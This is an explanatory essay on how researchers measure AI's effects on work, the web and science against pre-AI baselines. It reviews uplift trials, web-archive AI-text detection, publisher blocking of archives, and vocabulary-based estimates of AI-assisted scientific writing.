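Researchers call trials like METR's "human uplift studies". Governments and AI companies use them to judge, for example, whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the same design can test how well AI persuades people. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial that splits 110 people evenly between two groups can detect an effect of about 0.53 standard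 deviations. With 40% contamination, the true effect would have to be 0.89 standard deviations to be detected, which is larger than the effect of most things that help people at work.

According to the interviewees, the "without AI" condition varies widely between studies. Some give the comparison group web search, and others give it human experts or older software. A 20% uplift over a search engine is a different finding from a 20% uplift over a colleague, and the gap between the two comparisons will change as search engines add more AI. Interviewees suggested that researchers state exactly which tool or way of working AI is replacing and, where feasible, agree on standard comparison groups for common settings.

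The interviewees expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group usually can't get the drug. They suggested handing out restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that participants can admit to using AI. Some interviewees would then remove the rule-breakers from the data. This is risky because the people removed aren't typical and all come from one group. It is safer to keep everybody and use the admissions to estimate $c$.

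The treatment can also change during the study. One interviewee found that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, apparently after an unannounced update. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, including fixing the model version and randomizing whole teams if their members are likely to share what they learn. It also recommends a statistical significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for claiming a new effect. This is a sensible way to prevent false alarms, but it requires about 70% more participants.

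A long trial is still useful even if newer AI models come out before it ends. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices work on basic molecular biology lab tasks for eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and the others had only the internet. AI seemed to help with some steps, but it had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together. According to an account METR published, the study cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

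The results of the internet-only group remained useful after the result about those particular AI models went out of date, which happened soon. Experts had disagreed about how much a novice could do in a laboratory without AI, and later trials can now be compared with a measurement from 2025. The account proposes running such trials about twice a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an extra model at the same time adds little.

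### Comparing each model with the one before

Researchers can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published on November 30, in which all participants had eight hours of their own active time to speed up the same program for training an AI model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

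Nobody had to give up AI, and everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that AI does best. But one task can't represent all research, and the design measures only the speedup from one model to the next. Researchers could multiply these speedups together. If a later model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. To extend the comparison back to work without AI, they would also need a good measurement of Opus 4.6, or an earlier model, against unaided people. The best candidate for programmers is METR's second study, which METR doesn't trust.

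Using a company's own past as the baseline is cheaper than running an experiment. A small team spent 11 weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Before-and-after comparisons without a comparison group tend to produce ranges this wide.

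Another method is to infer the speedup from a formula. In a July note, METR (2026) works through a case in which AI multiplies researchers' output of code by $M$, and they spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding before AI. A standard economic formula then puts their overall speedup at

$$M^{\beta}$$

If people produce eight times as much code with AI and spent half their time coding before AI, this comes to $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8 times. If they had spent only 30% of their time coding, it would be 1.9 times. The result depends heavily on how people divided their working days before AI, which few employers recorded.

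### What companies and researchers can still do

Companies rarely give a new tool to everyone on the same day, and the delay can create a comparison group. Suppose a firm with 1,200 employees introduces an AI agent to 400 of them in January, 400 in May and 400 in September, in random order. From January to April, it can compare 400 users with 800 non-users. From May to August, it can compare 800 users with 400 non-users. From September everyone has the agent, so the firm can't measure effects that take longer than eight months to appear.

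Without random assignment, researchers can still use differences in when firms adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of code changes, work tickets and calendar events to compare 718 firms before and after each began using AI coding tools. Assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output or employment. With agents, reviewing code took longer, and reviewers sent more of it back. A trial that timed only the writing of code would have missed this. But the firms didn't adopt at random, so the study needs the same assumption of parallel trends as the payroll studies, and the method will run out of comparison firms as the last ones adopt.

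A firm can delay that by keeping a small group on its current AI tools for longer. If the firm with 1,200 employees keeps a random 60 of them on the old tools for a year, the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.37 standard deviations, which is large. Twenty such firms using the same measures could together detect an effect of 0.08. This would work best if the firms agreed on the measures before the rollout, because most of them will have no reason to agree afterwards. Some people in these groups will use the new tool on their own accounts, so the firms should also ask all employees what they use.

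Paying people to go without AI altogether may still be possible. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. Paying 100 people who earn $10,000 a month at that rate would cost $290,000, much less than the laboratory trial did. METR considers this evidence weak, partly because the answers varied enormously and the questions were hypothetical. It suggests repeating the survey and then actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Choosing those respondents at random would also create a comparison group. A fixed payment for everyone would bring back the problem of refusal, because people who ask for more than their whole salary would be the hardest to include and perhaps the most important.

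The remaining option is to time people on fixed tasks now and keep the results. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, suggests giving about 50 tasks to engineers with each new model and comparing their times with those of engineers who worked without AI. It estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 per model. It also points out that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, and that the existing unaided times come from tasks that are becoming too easy for AI. Collecting new unaided times would cost more. If 50 tasks took eight hours each without AI, and three people did each one at METR's original rate of $150 an hour, the total would be $180,000. Researchers could use that baseline for several years, as long as they kept the tasks off the internet, where AI companies could train on them.

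Fixed tasks also introduce bias, because people change what they do when AI makes some work faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for code. The old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight pieces of code, which would have taken 12 hours before, a gain of 50%. The value of the work rises by between 33% and 50%, because the extra code is worth less to the engineer than the first four pieces. METR's illustrative formula for value gives a gain of 41%.

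Timing a fixed set of old tasks therefore tends to understate AI's benefit, and timing whatever people do now tends to overstate it. The gap between the two estimates widens as AI improves. If code had originally taken five hours and AI cut it to one, the two methods would give estimates of 67% and 200%, while the gain in value would be 124%. To keep the gap small, researchers need to add new tasks every year and time some people doing them without AI while they still can.

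### Unaided skill as a fading baseline

All these designs assume that a person working without AI today performs as they would have if AI had never arrived. But most people in a comparison group have used AI before, and some may be out of practice at working without it. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes with AI. Without AI, it would have taken the same person 100 minutes in 2021, but now takes 120 through lack of practice. An experiment today would show that AI halves the time, though compared with 2021 it saves only 40%. Lost skill makes AI look more useful than it is, whereas refusal and contamination usually make it look less useful.

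Some evidence suggests that skills can suffer quickly. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had received AI help then solved 78% of test problems, compared with 85% for people who had not. The researchers excluded more than half of the participants, and somewhat more from the AI group, which could have distorted the comparison. But the gap widened to 78% versus 89% among people who had solved an initial problem correctly, and the researchers found a similar effect in reading comprehension. The experiments were short, so they don't show whether the loss would last or grow over years of use.

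A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the clinics' experienced doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and about 22% afterwards. The comparison was possible because the clinics recorded results from both periods and continued to do some examinations without AI. The study had no comparison clinics, though, and the doctors were doing many more colonoscopies after AI was introduced, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

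For the general population, the best baselines are international tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tested the literacy, numeracy and problem-solving of about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023, as chat assistants were coming into use. Its test of 15-year-olds, PISA, took place in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2025. Participants work under supervision, so the scores measure what they can do alone.

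Skills were also falling before AI could have affected them. Average PISA mathematics scores fell by about 15 points across OECD countries between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic, and adult literacy had stagnated or declined in most countries over the previous decade. A further fall after 2022 won't be evidence that AI harms skills unless it is faster than the earlier decline or larger among people who use AI more. Checking the second possibility requires asking test participants how they use AI.

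Few occupations have anything comparable. Employers and professional bodies could test a sample of accountants, translators or radiologists without AI this year and test the same people again later. The most informative participants would be those who trained before 2023 and still do some of their work without AI, and there will be fewer of them each year.

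## Archived web pages and the state of the information ecosystem

Online text is one of the few subjects for which researchers can still build a detailed baseline from before chat assistants, because archives saved copies of web pages at the time. Nobody can go back and time an accountant's work in 2021, for example. Two American nonprofits, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, have saved billions of pages. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine supplied most of the dates in the Facebook study. Common Crawl copies a large part of the public web about once a month and publishes the copies.

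The text of archived web pages is only part of the information ecosystem, a term for the people in a community, the technologies they use to exchange information, and what they produce. Researchers could also measure what people publish, who reads it, whether it is accurate, whether readers trust it, and who earns money from making it. Wanless and colleagues reviewed 133 existing indices and found that the major gap was in data over time, since most projects had measured something only once. For example, several projects had documented news outlet closures in the countries reviewed, but Wanless and colleagues found none that tracked closures from year to year.

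### Four questions for anyone measuring AI's influence

For a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harm AI might do to the information ecosystem. Just over a third expressed the fear that AI would undermine democratic decisions. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all were one-off surveys or experiments, for example on whether people could tell AI-made content from human work.

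The 16 participants, some of whom investigate abuses of AI, arrived at four questions that researchers need to answer:

1. How will they detect which content AI made?
2. What baseline will they compare it with?
3. Is the system a controlled one, such as a hospital, or a sprawling one, such as a country's politics?
4. What else affects the outcome, and how will they allow for it?

Online fraud has a fairly good pre-AI baseline because people were already reporting their losses. Influence operations have a poor one because investigators wrote them up as separate case studies and nobody counted them systematically. Some subjects need two baselines. To learn whether fabricated papers erode trust in science, researchers would need to know both how common unreliable papers used to be and what the public used to think of science.

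A hospital can answer the first question by recording each use of AI. Nobody keeps such a record for the web, so researchers have to guess from the text.

### New pages and all pages

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites that the Wayback Machine first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, at most one per site. They took the longest paragraph from the oldest saved copy of each page, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT.

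The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization, got a much lower figure. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of the sampled pages showed significant signs of AI authorship.

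The two figures are compatible because the first counts new sites and the second counts every page still online, including those from 2009. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 pages date from before ChatGPT and 300 from after it. If AI helped write 35% of the newer ones, that makes 105 pages, or 10.5% of the total. If new pages grew to 600 of every 1,000, the overall share would double to 21% even if the share among new pages stayed at 35%. The share among new pages is the better measure of how people write now, while the overall share better reflects what a reader might come across.

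Pew also found signs of AI on 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release. This matches the Wayback Machine study less closely than it appears to, because Pew's figure averages over pages from nearly four years, including 2023, when AI text was still rare. Its figure for the newest pages must therefore be higher. Pew explains that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and that those pages aren't a random selection.

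### Using old pages to test the detector

Detectors make two kinds of error. They miss some AI text, and they flag some human text. Let $s$ be the share of AI pages that the detector catches, $f$ the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, and $\pi$ the true share of AI pages. The share it flags is then

$$\text{observed} = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} - f}{s - f}$$

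If a detector catches 80% of AI pages ($s$), wrongly flags 3% of human pages ($f$), and flags 10% of pages overall, the true share of AI pages is 7/77, or 9.1%. A sample of 1,000 pages would contain about 91 AI pages, of which the detector catches 73, and 909 human pages, of which it wrongly flags 27.

The two errors nearly cancel out in this example, but they would not have in early 2023. If the same detector had flagged 3.5% of pages then, the true share would have been about 0.6%, and more than four in five of the flagged pages would have been written by humans. Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate $f$ from text written before November 2022, because hardly any of it came from AI and nearly everything the detector flags there is a mistake. In Pew's data, the flagged share of .com pages stayed between 1.04% and 1.09% in each half-year of 2021 and 2022, then rose to 1.63% in the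 first half of 2023. The 1.63% would be hard to interpret without the four earlier readings.

The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scored 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 to measure $f$ for each kind. With the settings used in the study, Pangram's free version wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of bilingual ones, apparently because site templates triggered it. If it flags 35% of bilingual pages today and catches 72.5% of AI text, the true share of bilingual pages that are AI-generated is about 15%.

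To check that those early flags were errors, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's newer commercial version on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used a similar check. Two unrelated detectors, each set to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022, flagged 39 and 31 of those old articles, with none in common. Among 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, they flagged 156 and 96, and both flagged 45 of the same articles. Detectors that work differently rarely make the same mistake, so those 45 are very probably AI text.

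Old pages can't be used to estimate the detection rate, $s$, because they contain no AI text. Researchers estimate it from text known to be AI-written, and their estimates vary widely. On the collections that Visokay and colleagues considered a fair test, the free version of Pangram caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages. Much of that text came from 2023 models. If newer models are harder to detect, the observed share will increasingly understate the true share. For example, suppose a detector with $f$ = 3% flags 20% of pages in both 2024 and 2027, but its detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. The true share would have risen from 22% to 30%. AI companies withdraw old models, so somebody has to save labeled samples from each one while it is still available.

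The false-positive rate $f$ may also change, because people who read AI text every day might start to write like it. The old pages give a good value of $f$ for how people wrote at the time, but there is no large body of text from after 2022 that researchers can be sure is human.

### Two results from one archive

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of all pages, and 33% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pew estimated 10% for English pages a month earlier, using the same archive and free detector.

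| | Pages counted | Period | Latest share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, English | August 2022 to May 2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, English | January 2021 to July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text, any language | January 2019 to August 2026 | 24% (33% for English only) |

Missed AI text can't account for the whole gap. If the true share were 33%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of AI pages to produce Pew's 10%, assuming a 1% false-positive rate. The two teams also set the detector differently. Pew chose a cutoff that matched Pangram's commercial product, while Visokay and colleagues used a looser one that flags more pages, whether AI-written or not, and then corrected for the errors statistically. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with too little text,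 which make up 42% of Common Crawl's captures. Pew describes no such filter. If 42% of its pages were menus, login screens and similar pages, its share among the rest would be 17%, still only about half of 33%.

The share in 2026 is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, but both studies found that it is rising and is several times higher on .com sites than on .edu and .gov sites. Visokay and colleagues also found that growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. About four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and clubs. Among the few hundred most central sites, 12% of pages had AI text, compared with 28% among the least central. Since people presumably visit the central sites more, the share of AI text in what they read is probably lower than 24%.

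This disagreement is easier to fix than the break in the Census Bureau's business survey, where nobody can go back and ask the old question. The archived pages still exist, so anyone can run one detector with one cutoff over all the years, and do it again when a better detector comes out.

### Did the web get worse?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about what AI text does to the internet. They surveyed 853 American adults, about 300 for each belief, and between 61% and 83% leaned toward agreeing with each one. They then checked whether a measure of each problem rose and fell with the share of AI text from month to month:

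| Belief about the web as AI text spreads | Measure | Correlation with AI share | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | Yes |
| False claims become more common | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
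| Texts become longer and emptier | How far a file can be compressed | −0.02 | No |
| Styles become uniform | Overlap in short letter sequences | 0.24 | No |

The four negative results are weak evidence that nothing happened. With 33 monthly samples, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is close to 0.5 or stronger. The accuracy test was especially small, with fifty fact-checkers each examining claims from five articles. That is at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, so the test could easily have missed a real increase in false claims.

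The two positive results also need careful interpretation. Anything that rose steadily between 2022 and 2025 will correlate with the share of AI text, whatever the cause. Pages classified as AI-made scored twice as high for positive sentiment as the others (0.70 against 0.34). But if businesses use AI mainly for marketing, which is cheerful whoever writes it, the pages would differ in tone even if AI had changed nothing.

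The series starts only a few months before ChatGPT's release, too late to show whether the web was already becoming more cheerful. The Wayback Machine holds pages from the decades before, so researchers could still look for an earlier trend by running the same measures on samples from 2015 to 2022. Most of the measures need only computing time, but fact-checking requires paying people, and evidence about a claim from 2016 gets harder to find as other pages disappear.

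### Publishers are leaving the archive

All of this depends on someone continuing to save pages, and many news publishers have started to block archiving because they fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the Wayback Machine to train models. By April 2026, 241 sites were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler, including those of *The New York Times* and *USA Today* (Fortune, 2026). A May count by Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab found 382 news sites doing so, over 50% more than in January (heise online, *Fighting AI training*). More than 340 of them were local, including papers owned by large chains such as McClatchy and Tribune Publishing (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles this way, and the Archive has controls meant to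 prevent bulk copying. Reddit also limits the Archive's access (Techdirt, 2026, *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*).

The digital rights group EFF points out that an archived copy is often the only reliable record of what an article said before the publisher edited or removed it. Blocking the Archive's crawler also distorts measurements of AI text. Suppose the Archive saves 1,000 new pages, of which AI helped write 350 and human newspaper reporters wrote 100. If the newspapers block the crawler, the share of AI text among saved pages rises from 35% to 39%, although nothing on the web has changed. Researchers can guard against this by calculating the trend separately for sites that have always been open to crawlers, but they can't recover the missing articles. A publisher that fears copying could still deposit its pages with a library on the condition that nobody may read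 them for ten years.

Web archives have always been incomplete. Common Crawl misses pages behind logins and paywalls, as well as posts inside apps, so it leaves out much of social media. AI-text detectors are also unreliable on very short texts, so even a complete collection of posts would be hard to classify.

### Who reads it, and who gets paid

An archived page does not show how many people read it. Researchers used to get some of that information for social media from the platforms. CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, let journalists and academics follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram until Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users of its data the same year. Studies that relied on these sources provide a baseline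 from before ChatGPT, but researchers often cannot repeat the measurements.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that isn't public. They could ask a platform for any records it kept from 2021, so part of the lost baseline may be recoverable. Platforms don't always cooperate, though. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers studying other countries have no comparable right.

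Search engines are another gap, because nobody archives what Google shows each person. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and again in 2025 and recorded how often Google put an AI-written answer on the results page. Because the searches were identical, any change had to come from Google and not from what people looked for. In the United States, the share with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. For searches about Covid, it rose from 1% to 66%. The number of countries where such answers appeared rose from 7 to 229, so for 222 countries the 2024 round is a baseline from before AI answers appeared. Google doesn't usually announce such changes, and nobody could reconstruct the 2024 results today.

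France and Turkey had no AI answers in 2025, so they could serve as comparison countries, as Unitel and Multitel did for Notel. Someone who counted visitors to news sites in France and its neighbors that year could use difference-in-differences to estimate how AI answers affected traffic to those sites.

Studies so far have been less careful. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because Google shows AI answers mostly for questions and rarely when someone types a website's name to get to it, which is when people are most likely to click. The browsing data behind this kind of analysis are also limited. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) covers 900 American adults in a single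 month, March 2025, when about six in ten of them visited a search page with an AI summary. But those people had already answered a survey on the same panel in November 2023, six months before Google introduced the summaries across the United States. If Ipsos, the polling company that runs the panel, kept its members' browsing records from that winter, researchers could compare the same people before and after.

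Clicks matter because publishers earn money from visitors. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) cites a projection that visits from search engines will fall by more than 40% within three years. But visits from Facebook had already fallen 43% over the previous three years, and visits from X had fallen 46%. A newspaper that closes in 2028 might have closed without AI, and only records of its traffic by source could help show whether it would have.

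Many publishers no longer have records of their web traffic from before ChatGPT. In July 2024 Google began deleting the data held in the old version of Google Analytics, the most common tool for counting website visits, and sites that hadn't exported their figures lost them. Wanless and colleagues would require news outlets to report their subscriptions and web traffic regularly, with yearly surveys as a check. A publisher can start on its own by saving its monthly visits from search, social media and chatbots, along with its income and number of reporters.

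### Trust, and questions people no longer post

Archived web pages don't record how much people trust the news, so researchers have to survey them. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University has done so for more than a decade, in a yearly online survey that now covers nearly 50 countries and territories. The share of people who said they trusted most news most of the time rose from 38% in 2020 to 44% in 2021, during the pandemic. It fell to 42% in early 2022 and 40% in early 2023, and was still 40% in 2025. A study that used 2021 as its baseline would find a four-point fall as chat assistants spread, but half of that fall came before ChatGPT existed and the rest had appeared within weeks of its release. A study that used 2020 would find a two-point rise. The list of countries also grew, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

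In surveys, people also say they use AI to find information. Şimşek reports that 24% did so weekly by December 2025, and 40% of those aged 18 to 24, after use had doubled within a year. It is harder to find out what they asked. In 2021, a programmer with an error might have posted it on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, where others could find the answer and archives could copy it. Now the programmer can ask a chatbot instead. Archives can show how many fewer questions people post, but only the AI companies' logs contain the questions that moved to chatbots and the answers people received.

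## Publication records and the productivity of science

Scientific papers are much easier to trace than questions to a chatbot. Databases record each paper's date, its authors' names and employers, and the earlier work it cites, so anyone can still count what chemists published in 2015. Science therefore has the best retrospective baseline of the subjects AI may be changing.

Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, found that the world's output of papers in the Web of Science database grew by 5.5% a year between 2000 and 2021. Papers per university researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 a year, but levelled off after 2015. Because the trend was nearly flat before chat assistants, a jump to 4.5 papers per researcher by 2028 would stand out. World output fell by 5% in 2023, which Tijssen and colleagues attribute to the pandemic, so growth measured from that year would be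 partly a recovery.

A jump in the number of papers would be hard to interpret. Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the counting of papers in the 1960s, warned that it's easier to make such a measurement than to work out what it measures. Paper counts were a tolerable measure of productivity as long as every paper took a lot of work to write. Suppose a laboratory has 1,200 hours a year and each paper takes 300 hours of research and 100 of writing, so it publishes three papers. AI then cuts the writing to 20 hours per paper. If the lab spends the time saved on more research, it can publish 3.75 papers a year, a real gain of 25%. But it could also do the same 900 hours of research as before and split the results into six thin papers, which would double its count without any new findings and leave 180 hours to spare.

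### Traces of AI in the vocabulary

To interpret the counts, researchers need to know which papers AI helped write. Statisticians estimated the pandemic's toll by comparing deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They extended the 2021–2022 trend in a straight line to estimate each word's 2024 share without AI, $q$, and compared it with the observed share, $p$. They left out 2023 because AI could already have affected it.

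The difference, $p - q$, is a lower bound on the share of abstracts processed with AI. For example, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so scientists probably used AI on at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is higher, because AI edits many abstracts without adding that word, and some edited abstracts would have contained it anyway. Counting abstracts with at least one word from a longer list raises the bound. Ten common words, such as "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. Kobak and colleagues settled on a lower bound of 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

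The long record helped show that this was unusual. From 2013 to 2019, no word's frequency exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point, even during the Ebola and Zika epidemics. The pandemic made many words more common, but nearly all described its subject matter, like "respiratory". The words that became much more common in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that suit any topic.

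Two of the same researchers later found a way to get from a lower bound to an estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from an equation much like the one for AI-text detectors. If $\beta$ is the share of texts that went through AI, and $m$ is the share of those texts that contain a given word, then

$$p = (1-\beta)\,q + \beta\,m$$

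and, because $m$ can't be more than 1,

$$\beta = \frac{p-q}{m-q} \ge \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 percentage points, but the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If the word list is long enough that nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one word from it, $m$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share.

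Holzwarth and colleagues applied this to the full text of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, with 2018–2022 as the baseline. By December 2025, 89% of papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In passages of equal length, scientists were about twice as likely to have used AI in the discussion (68%) as in the description of methods (32%).

The estimate depends on $q$, which gets less certain every year. In an invented example, 20% of papers would have contained none of the listed words without AI, and only 2.2% contain none now, so the estimated share is 89%. If scientists have picked up the vocabulary from reading AI text, and only 10% of papers would now lack those words without AI, the true share is 78%. Scientists who deliberately avoid words like "delves" make the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small so far, and their figures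 are consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing. By 2030, a linear extrapolation from 2018–2022 will be a poor guide to how people would write without AI.

Even a perfect figure would cover only AI use in writing. A biologist who had AI correct a paper's grammar would count the same as one who had it analyze the data.

### Who counts as an AI user

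In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues also use the words in papers to identify scientists who use AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They count a later abstract as AI-assisted if its mix of words is close enough to the rewritten versions, and an author as an AI user from the first such paper onward.

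Kusumegi and colleagues then compared these authors, before and after they started using AI, with similar authors who showed no sign of AI use. AI users' output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv and by 60% on the social science archive SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43–89%) and smallest for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24–46%). This fits the idea that AI mainly saved people the work of writing in a second language.

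Identifying AI users from their papers creates a bias, because people who write more papers have more chances to be flagged. If the method wrongly flags 5% of human abstracts, an author who wrote one paper without AI has a 5% chance of being labeled an AI user, and an author who wrote ten has about a 40% chance. Timing can also mislead, because a sociologist with three finished projects to write up might turn to AI to clear the backlog, and the three papers would then look like an effect of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found that the gains remained under other detection methods and thresholds, but they don't present the gains as proof of causation.

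They also found that papers written without AI were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they had longer sentences and longer words, while AI-assisted papers with those features were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Anyone who used complex prose as an easy measure of quality in 2021 would need a different measure now.

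*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) instead defines AI users by whether their papers use AI as a research method, such as a neural network that sorts images of cells. The team trained a language model to recognize such papers from their titles and abstracts. Of 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, the model identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Measured against experts' judgments, it scored 0.875 on a standard scale that combines missed papers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

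Scientists who used AI in this sense published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of that difference could come from selection, since well-funded groups with plenty of data are the most likely to take up AI. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't remove every difference between the groups. Machine learning alone is unlikely to have tripled their output.

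Hao and colleagues also measured the range of subjects the papers cover. They used another model to place each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared the spread of random batches. The spread was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who used AI for writing went on to cite more books, newer papers and less famous ones. Both findings can be true, because each chemist, for example, may read more widely while chemists as a group crowd onto the problems with the most data.

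The evidence on reading comes from arXiv's unusually good records of 246 million views and downloads, which include the search engine that sent the reader. Kusumegi and colleagues used readers arriving from Google as the comparison group for those arriving from Bing after Microsoft added an AI chat to Bing in February 2023. Bing's readers opened books at a 26% higher rate than the comparison implied. Researchers could hardly repeat this study today, because Google now gives AI answers too.

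### Hours saved, hypotheses waiting

Publication databases don't record how long the work took, so researchers have asked scientists about their time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

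The seven hours are a guess about what would have happened without AI, and the programmers in METR's first trial guessed wrong about whether AI had saved them time. The answers about backlogs are hard to interpret because scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and nobody asked this question in 2019. If 40% would have reported a growing backlog then too, the finding is little evidence of an effect from AI. Future surveys can repeat the question and use the 2026 answers as the baseline.

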